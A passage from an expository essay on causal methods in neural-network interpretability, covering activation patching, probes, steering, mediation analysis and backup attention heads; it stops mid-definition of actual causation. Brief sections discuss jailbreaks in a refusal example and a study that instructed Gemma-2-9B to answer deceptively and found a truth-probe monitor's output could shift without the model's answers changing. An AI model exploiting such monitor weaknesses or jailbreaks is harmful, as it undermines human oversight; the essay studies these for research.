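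Geiger and colleagues accept part of this. They hold that a bare function is not a computational model, and that any precise claim that a physical object runs an algorithm must start by describing the object as a causal model. The second premise should therefore say that a structural causal model *describes* a forward pass on a computer. Interventionism needs this correction anyway, because Woodward's conditions are already about causes, and applying them to a formula cannot turn it into a causal process. Patching an activation changes the contents of a computer's memory, and this changes what the computer does next.

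The opposite objection is that the voltages in the chip do all the causing and "h1" is only a label for some of them. Some philosophers require a continuous physical process that carries energy or something similar from cause to effect. Their theories have trouble explaining how a gardener can kill a plant by not watering it, since nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. Interventionists count the gardener's failure as a cause because watering would have saved the plant.

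They also accept quite abstract causes. The ratio of males to females in a population depends on the resources parents need to raise each sex, regardless of which particular births produce the ratio. The variable h1 is an abstract cause of the same kind. Many voltage patterns can store the number 2, and the differences between them do not affect the output as long as the chip works properly. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are any causes above the level of physics. If there are none, genes and neurons cause nothing either, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

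A more specific objection is that the causal graph depends on how one writes the function. For example, y = 2(3x) and y = 6x are the same function, but only the first has an intermediate variable, m = 3x, to intervene on. A third version could compute m but never use it to compute y.

| Equations | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = 1 with m set to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3x, y = 2m | 6 | 10 |
| m = 3x, y = 6x | 6 | 6 |
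| y = 6x | 6 | there is no m to set |

The first two versions produce the same values of m and y in every undisturbed run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls systems like these "observationally equivalent". They differ only under intervention, which shows that m is a cause of y in the first version and a by-product in the second. x is a *direct* cause of y in every version except the first, where changing x while holding m fixed does not change y.

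Interventionists reply that the correct version is the one that predicts what would happen under interventions on the system. The function y = 6x is the same in all three versions, so choosing between them requires intervening on a running network. Engineers can merge two successive linear layers into one by multiplying their weights, which would turn the first version into the third. The merged network would produce the same outputs without the intermediate cause.

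Researchers have some freedom in choosing variables for the same network. For the small network, they can use either the two hidden units or the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h1 − h2. Both units cause the output in the first description, while in the second only s does, and d is a by-product like m in the second row of the table. Unlike the rows of the table, these two descriptions always give the same predictions about experiments. For example, the earlier shift of the activations from (2, 0) to (1, 1) sets both units to 1 in the first description and changes only d, from 2 to 0, in the second, but the predicted output is the same.

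Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one translation of a model's variables yields a second causal model that agrees with the first about matching interventions, although a simple intervention in one may be complicated in the other. So whether "h1 causes the output" is true depends on the choice of variables, but once someone has chosen them, it is a matter of fact. A further problem is which translations to allow when saying that a network implements an algorithm.

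### Interventions that disturb too much

The objection to the third premise is that overwriting activations may reveal little about how the network ordinarily works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patching can easily produce activations that no input would. Suppose that for one class of inputs, the activations of two units fill a disc of radius 5 around zero. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, the same happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes. They also tested three common methods on language models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

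This is harmless for claims about the output if the change has no effect on any later layer. For example, no input produces the state (1, 1), but shifting (2, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the output the same. Grant and colleagues worry more about changes that activate a pathway the network never normally uses. Suppose the small network's output included an extra term, ten times the smaller of h1 and h2. At least one unit is zero in every ordinary run, so the term would always be zero and go unnoticed. Patching h1 = 2 into the run on (1, 4) would then give 2 + 3 + 20 = 25. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found almost no sign of such pathways behind successful interventions in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, but found some candidates in Qwen2.5-7B.

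Interventionists can answer that none of Woodward's conditions requires X to take a value it would reach by itself. The network really would output 25, but that isn't relevant to explaining ordinary runs. Similarly, Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, can explain a kitchen scale even though the law fails when a spring is stretched too far. Researchers who want to explain ordinary behaviour should likewise stay close to ordinary states. Patching helps, as Geiger and colleagues note, because it uses only values that the activation takes on actual inputs. It doesn't fully solve the problem, though, since the patch into (1, 4) also used an ordinary value.

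An intervention can be fat-handed between two overlapping features, as well as between a whole and its parts. Suppose a network stores feature A along the direction (1, 0) and feature B along (0.6, 0.8), and later layers read each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. When only B is present, with strength 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and B's reading is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A researcher then ablates A by setting the first coordinate to zero. This should change nothing, since A was absent, but B's reading falls to 0.64. If B also affects the output, the ablation breaks Woodward's fourth condition.

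With two features, the researcher can avoid this by changing the activations only in directions perpendicular to B's. But if three features lie along different lines in the same plane, no direction in that plane is perpendicular to two of them, so changing one feature's reading always changes at least one other. If the superposition conjecture is right, large networks are often in this position. Millière and Buckner cite distributed representations as one reason why ablation can reveal only a limited amount about what a part does.

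Some of this interference may not matter, because small disturbances can have little effect on later layers. Researchers can also measure it with a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes one for testing whether a language model's explanation of its own answer draws on the cue that led to the answer. Replacing the internal representation of one cue with that of another must shift the explanation towards the second cue, and must shift it more than a matched intervention that carries no information about the cue's identity. The same standard would suit claims about any feature. If an uninformative change of the same size has the same effect, the researcher has learned that the network is sensitive to disturbance at that point, but little about the feature.

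### Causes of an output and causes in training

Someone who asks why a network did something may want to know which activations produced the output in that run, or what in training gave the network weights that make it respond this way. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew a similar distinction between the internal mechanisms that account for an event and the event's causal history.

A causal model of the forward pass cannot be used to answer the question about training, because the weights are fixed parts of its functions, not variables. Answering that question requires a larger model in which the starting weights, the data and the training method cause the final weights, which then cause the output together with an input.

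The function y = 6x shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose a network computes m = w1 × x and then y = w2 × m, and someone trains it to output 6 when x is 1. Any two weights whose product is 6 will work. If training follows the slope of the error downhill in very small steps, w1² − w2² stays constant. Starting weights of 2.25 and 0.25 therefore become 3 and 2, while starting weights of 1 and 1 both become about 2.45. Both networks learn y = 6x from the same training data, but when x is 1, m is 3 in the first network and about 2.45 in the second.

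There are two explanations for why m equals 3 in the first network. In the forward pass, m is 3 because x is 1 and w1 is 3. The training explanation is that the weights started at 2.25 and 0.25, since the data explain only why the product of the trained weights is 6. Intervening on x and measuring m would confirm the first explanation. To establish the second, a researcher would have to retrain the network from different starting weights.

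These two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. If an attention head continues repeated text, the model may well have learned it because copying reduced its training error, but ablating the head in the finished model is not evidence for that explanation.

For one fixed network with a known range of behaviour, Geiger and colleagues doubt that anyone could ask for more than the first kind of causal explanation. In practice, people often also want to predict how further training will change a network, which requires knowing how it learns. The two networks above give identical outputs but would respond differently to training on new data, because training changes the output at a speed proportional to w1² + w2², which is 13 for the first and 12 for the second.

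## What probes, interventions and counterfactuals each establish

A causal model of the forward pass can answer several kinds of question. Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs. The first rung covers association, meaning which values go together in undisturbed runs. The second covers intervention, meaning what happens, usually on average, when someone sets a variable. The third covers counterfactuals, meaning what the output of a run that has already happened would have been if a variable had taken another value. Evidence from a lower rung does not generally settle a question on a higher one.

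Over the four inputs (3, 1), (1, 4), (2, 2) and (5, 1), the small network gives a different number on each rung.

| Rung | Question | Outputs involved | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What is the average output in runs where h1 is 0? | 3 and 0 | 1.5 |
| Intervention | What is the average output if someone sets h1 to 0 in every run? | 0, 3, 0 and 0 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual | On (3, 1), where the output was 2, what would it have been if h1 had been 0? | 0 | 0 |

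Each answer is the value of a different estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. "What does h1 do?" is too vague to have an estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should name their estimand before they choose a method, because a method can estimate a quantity very well without answering the question.

### Refusal on the three rungs

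Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Let x be the prompt, let h be the activations at one layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

On the first rung, the researcher asks whether the activations predict refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) ≠ p(y). The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. If the probe predicts refusal on new prompts, refusal is decodable from this layer. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes.

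On the second rung, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h′ and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y). If refusals become more common, intervening at this layer changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

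On the third rung, the researcher starts with a prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded, and the activations h₀ and harmful answer y₀ from that run. The task is to find activations h′ that would have made the model refuse in that run, a condition that Joshi and colleagues' notation expresses as y_{h ← h′}(x₀) = 1. The same change may not work for any other prompt.

Working on the right rung is not enough if several answers fit the evidence equally well, which is the problem of identifiability.

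### How often the wording outruns the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method used with the rung its wording implied. They placed probing on the first rung, association, and patching, ablation and steering on the second, intervention. They placed the word "predicts" on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third.

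Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) used wording from a higher rung than the method's. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. A typical one-rung gap was a patching result described as showing that an attention head "performs" a task, and a typical two-rung gap was a successful probe described as showing that a model "encodes" a property. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain the stronger wording.

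A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of this work under human oversight, reading the papers, extracting the claims and assigning the rungs according to a codebook. When 43 claims were checked against the original papers, 16% needed correction, mostly about where in the paper the claim appeared. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all 186 claims again, producing gap rates from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5's rate was 41.9% when it worked from a single fixed prompt, almost 12 points below its first result.

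The seven models agreed more on the rung of the method than on the rung of the wording. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for method and 0.56 for wording. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. All seven models agreed on the rung of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Even where they agreed, they may have made the same mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same text.

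A bigger problem is that the first annotation placed no method on the third rung, so every claim containing "encodes" or "the circuit" counted as a gap. The result depends heavily on whether such words make counterfactual claims. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps rested only on such conventions, the share of claims with gaps fell to 47.0%. The survey is good evidence that the field words its claims loosely, but weak evidence that this share is close to one half. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the survey as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy.

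### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their argument relies on Pearl's three steps for answering counterfactual questions. The first, abduction, is to use the observed run to infer the unobserved factors that helped produce it. The second, action, is to set the variable to its new value. The third, prediction, is to work out the result with the unobserved factors held fixed.

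In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what it would have output if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it has on "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

This would be a serious objection in medicine, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, and unrecorded facts about the patient's health affect recovery. A trial can therefore estimate a drug's average effect but not its effect on any one patient. But a network has no such unrecorded facts, because its input and weights determine every activation and output. Its equations are the structural model, so abduction requires only the original prompt, and prediction is a second forward pass with one activation changed. The second-rung average of 0.75 in the table above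 is taken over four counterfactuals, one for each input.

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, which makes abduction harder. Suppose a model refuses whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its refusal probability. In the observed run, that probability was 0.3 and the model complied. A patch would have raised the probability to 0.7, so in fresh runs the patched model refuses 70% of the time. But because the model complied in the observed run, the random number in that run must have been at least 0.3. The patch would have changed the answer only if the number was also below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If the software recorded the number as 0.6, we know the patched model would have refused. The answers on the second and third rungs therefore differ in this case, but storing the random number is enough to answer the counterfactual question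 exactly.

A researcher can test the counterfactual claim that a part of the network was necessary on a given input by ablating that part and rerunning the prompt. The claim that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable is therefore too strong for counterfactuals about activations, such as this one.

Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to evaluate because they don't specify an exact change to the activations. To compute whether a model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", someone must first decide which change in its activations would count as recognising harm. The same is true if we ask what the small network would have output on the input (3, 1) if it had treated x1 as the smaller number. Setting the hidden units to (0, 1) fits that description and gives an output of 1, but setting them to (0, 3) fits it equally well and gives 3. Both outputs can be computed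 exactly, but the question doesn't determine which of them is the answer.

Researchers also have to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose a = x, b = a and y = a + b, with x = 1, so the output y is 2. Setting a to 0 changes y to 0 if b is recomputed, but to 1 if b keeps its original value. Similarly, a researcher who patches a chatbot at the first word of its reply has to decide whether to keep the rest of the reply or let the model write it again. Both can be computed, but only the second includes the effect the patch has by changing later words.

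### When an activation represents a property

Counterfactuals about concepts depend on claims such as "this activation represents harm". Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, which makes such claims trivial. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word as philosophers of cognitive science do, for something that helps explain how a system performs a task. She proposes three criteria for saying that a part's activations, taken over all the inputs of a task, represent a property:

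1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activation to get the property wrong on some input.

The third criterion responds to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they see a fox at dusk. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is never mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must deal with this problem. Information alone may not leave room for error either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so.

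Each criterion calls for a different experiment. A probe is enough to test for information. Suppose half the sentences in a task have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so learning a subject's number provides one bit of information. If a probe's average cross-entropy loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. A poor score is less informative, since a better probe might succeed. A good score can also mislead because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a sufficiently powerful probe can exploit noise. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the labels and rejecting any type of probe that still learns them.

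To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to make the property harder to decode while leaving other information intact, and then check whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Harding describes a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model uses the subject's number, erasing it should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead chose "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its behaviour would have changed, but the change would not be evidence that it had been using number.

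To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes an input that the model gets wrong, shifts the activation towards representing the correct value and checks whether the answer improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, editing the activation until probes classify the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Patching in an activation from another sentence is not always a substitute, because it shows what BERT would have done in the state produced by that sentence, and BERT may have misrepresented that sentence too.

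Ideally, the edit in these experiments would affect every plausible probe for the chosen property and leave the probes for all other properties unchanged. Nobody can check every property, so the evidence for a representation is a matter of degree. Harding suggests checking the properties that matter to rival explanations and comparing the edit with random changes of the same size.

Some philosophers reject parts of this account. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its purpose of specifying when a model has beliefs.

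Testing whether an edit to an activation can correct a model's wrong answer is worthwhile, whatever the experiment's place in a theory of representation. Correcting a wrong answer is stronger evidence that the researcher has labelled the activation correctly than spoiling a right one, because many kinds of damage cause errors but few fix them. This holds only if the edit doesn't simply push every answer in the same direction.

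### Decodable, used and controllable

When researchers say that a model represents a property, they may mean that a probe can decode it, that the model uses it, or that they can control the model's behaviour by changing it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how much the first two can differ in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count. The model learned to count up to ten black shapes in an image perfectly. It has activations for each patch of the image and for an extra summary token, and a classifier at the end uses the summary token's activations to produce the answer.

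In the final layers, a probe applied to a patch containing an object recovers the total count with more than 90% accuracy. But replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count has no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token no longer receives information from the patches by this point.

The pattern is reversed in the middle layers. Probes recover the count poorly, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changes the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object appears in both images. A researcher who used probe accuracy to decide where to intervene would choose the wrong layers. With three or four objects, the same kind of intervention often produced a count between those of the two images. The middle-layer activations clearly influence the answer, but it is less clear that they represent the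 count.

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple α of a vector v to the activations h. If p(y | do(h := h + αv)) changes with α, the vector gives some control over the output, but it may not correspond to any variable the model uses, as the small network shows.

Suppose a researcher compares the inputs (5, 1) and (2, 1), which differ only in x1. Their hidden activations are (4, 0) and (1, 0), so the researcher interprets the difference, v = (3, 0), as "x1 is larger by 3". Adding v to the activations for (2, 1) gives an output of 4, which is correct for (5, 1). On every input, adding v raises the output by 3 and adding 2v raises it by 6. But for the input (1, 4), adding v gives an output of 6, whereas raising x1 by 3 would give the input (4, 4) and an output of 0. The vector reliably raises the output, but it doesn't mean "x1 is larger by 3", and only a test on a different kind of input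 reveals this. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues want evidence that a steering vector works on new kinds of data, affects little else and combines properly with the model's other computations.

A decodable property can also be hard to control. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes were informative. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had a spatially selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In BAGEL, the same type of intervention had an effect of −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and changing 16 dimensions at once also produced no selective effect. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that hierarchical relations could often be decoded from directions in Qwen3 14B, but these directions had only weak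 control over the model's word predictions.

Even a direction that does influence behaviour can consist largely of components that have little effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and studied a probe for the truth of factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

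Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. However, the probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own output, so the output of a monitor built on this probe could change even when the model's answers stayed the same. Some of the difference in answers is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the model. The difference was also smaller on statements not used for the ranking, where ablating shared features changed 12.2% of answers and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

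On 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", but accuracy did not rise above its original 40%. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features carry evidence for "True". But features that only made the model favour the word "True" would produce the same pattern. Asking whether each statement is mistaken could distinguish the two explanations, because calling a statement true would then require a different word.

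## Necessary parts, sufficient parts and backup pathways

Saying that part of a network causes a behaviour can mean that the part is necessary, so the behaviour would fail without it, or that it is sufficient, so supplying its activation is enough to produce the behaviour. These claims need different experiments, and a part can pass one and fail the other.

### AND gates and OR gates

Suppose two units, A and B, each output 0 or 1 and feed a third unit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. ReLU units can compute both, AND as ReLU(A + B − 1) and OR as A + B − ReLU(A + B − 1).

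| Gate | Both inputs on | Both on, then A removed | Both inputs off | Both off, then A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing A breaks only the AND gate. When both inputs are disabled, restoring A alone repairs only the OR gate. Each input is therefore necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate.

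*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses AND and OR gates to explain why the direction of a patch matters. The researcher picks a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the opposite.

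Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves the word "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron works even though everything before it is still corrupted, because the neuron's patched value was computed from clean inputs.

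An automated search can make the problem worse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a search that denoises the inputs of an AND gate, A and B, one at a time. Denoising A changes nothing, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves it denoised. Denoising B then restores the output, so the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A.

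### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular variable, called the mediator. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. Suppose a patient's health score is 5 × drug − 2 × aspirin, and patients take aspirin exactly when they take the drug. The drug's total effect is 5 − 2 = 3. Its direct effect, which is its effect without aspirin, is 5. Its indirect effect, which is the aspirin's effect without the drug, is −2.

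The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here, but they do not always do so. If an input x switches on both A and B in one of the gates, and A is the mediator, the indirect effect is the result of restoring A alone, and the direct effect is the result of switching x on while holding A off.

| Output | Total effect | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health score | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
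| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is the total effect minus the indirect and direct effects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that denoising measures the indirect effect as defined here, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. For the AND gate, noising A gives 0 + 1 = 1, and for the OR gate it gives 1 − 1 = 0. The terminology is confusing because Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect", which is Pearl's name for the denoising quantity.

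In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, which bypasses the neuron, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

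On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is nonlinear.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the prompts, which differed by a single word in Vig and colleagues' experiment. They show that the interaction is small when changing the prompt barely affects the mediator or the rest of the network, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. On the task described next, noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small similarly if the corrupted prompt swaps the names in the sentence (rank correlation 0.92), but much less similarly if it uses unrelated names (0.51).

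### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case of backup parts comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, but its circuit for this task is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate important parts.

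The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assigned these steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the correct answer.

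Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the model's score (logit) for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, the difference was still 87% as large.

If the model uses this algorithm, it should also make more mistakes when both "John" and "Mary" occur twice, because detecting duplicates no longer separates the names. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Repeating "John" instead did not increase the error rate, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

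When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, however, the score fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the output, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". An analyst who relied on this ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

"Interpretability in the Wild" therefore requires circuits to be *complete*, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit that contains only one branch of an OR gate fails this test, because removing that branch disables the circuit but not the model. The paper's circuit passed when random sets of heads or whole groups were removed, but a search for the worst cases found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

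Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backups more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part under any method that examines parts one at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head both with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are gone. This method scored 0.94 at picking out the documented backups, on a measure where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best method that used only the intact model scored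 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

The label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they work alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. Another backup helps slightly in the intact model (0.05) and more when the name movers are absent (0.31). Yet another harms performance in the intact model (−0.36) but improves it when the name movers are absent (0.24).

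### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect was the layer's effect on the score of the most likely next word when all later layers were held at their original outputs. The total effect was the effect of ablating the layer when later layers could change in response. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation may also disrupt later layers.

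Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. This shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

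Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair of individual heads occurs across model families and sizes but is imperfect. It occurs even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or perceptron layers to compensate for them. This is partly because the model rescales its activations before producing an output. Suppose the final activations are (4, 3) and the model divides them by their length, 5, so that the first number, which supports the answer, becomes 0.8. Removing a head that wrote (2, 0) leaves (2, 3), whose length is about 3.6. The first number then becomes 0.55, instead of the 0.4 it would be if the model still divided by 5.

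Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much self-repair involves no backup. In their account, some parts always push against a main part in proportion to its signal, so removing the main part also removes the opposition. The table compares such a counterweight with a backup that switches on only when the main part writes less than 1. The network with the counterweight also receives a constant 3 from its other parts, and the network with the backup receives a constant 1.

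| Main part writes | Counterweight writes | Output of first network | Backup writes | Output of second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In both networks, removing the main part, which writes 4, lowers the output by only 2. Halving that part's signal can distinguish the two networks, but removing it completely cannot.

Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they gradually shifted the activations of one or two important neurons from their normal values towards their values for the opposite statement. Of the 81 later directions these neurons could affect, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the shift, with 52 moving against the important neurons and 16 moving with them. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at intermediate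 settings fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed such a line, all moving against the main signal.

This is good evidence that many compensating parts don't switch on suddenly, but weaker evidence that they compensate only by reducing opposition that was already there. A head that already helps a little, and helps steadily more as the main part weakens, would produce the same downward line. Taken together, the eight backups that Gong and colleagues measured were already helping before the removal.

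### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same difficulty in analysing everyday causes. On a simple counterfactual account, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. In a case of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the account implies that neither caused it to shatter. In a case of *preemption*, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Suzy's rock is clearly the cause, but the account implies that it is not, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway.

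Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this account along with its problems. An OR gate with both inputs on is a case of overdetermination, and backup heads are a case of preemption. Mueller says simple ablation would find the main part and miss the backup. This is true only when the backup compensates imperfectly, as the measured ones do, because a perfect backup would hide the main part too.

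Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since parts with similar roles usually add to each other's effects. Later measurements show behavior close to that of an OR gate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that restoring one name mover head raises the score by 2.58, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.29. Other heads responding to its absence could also produce this difference.

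Counterfactual dependence also isn't always transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a researcher can find that one attention head strongly affects a second, and that the second strongly affects the output, without showing that the first head affects the output.

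Mueller nevertheless recommends keeping some parts whose effects are only local. Earlier researchers had found a feature in the small language model Pythia-70M that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit did not show what produced it. Mueller traced the causes of this feature instead of the output, and found that features for individual numbers feed into features for lists of numbers, which then feed into features for increasing sequences.

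### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause*, meaning what caused a particular outcome in a particular case, in *Causes and Explanations*. In the version that Halpern later preferred, given in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
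2. For some other value of X, the outcome would not have occurred if certain other variables (possibly none) had kept their actual values.
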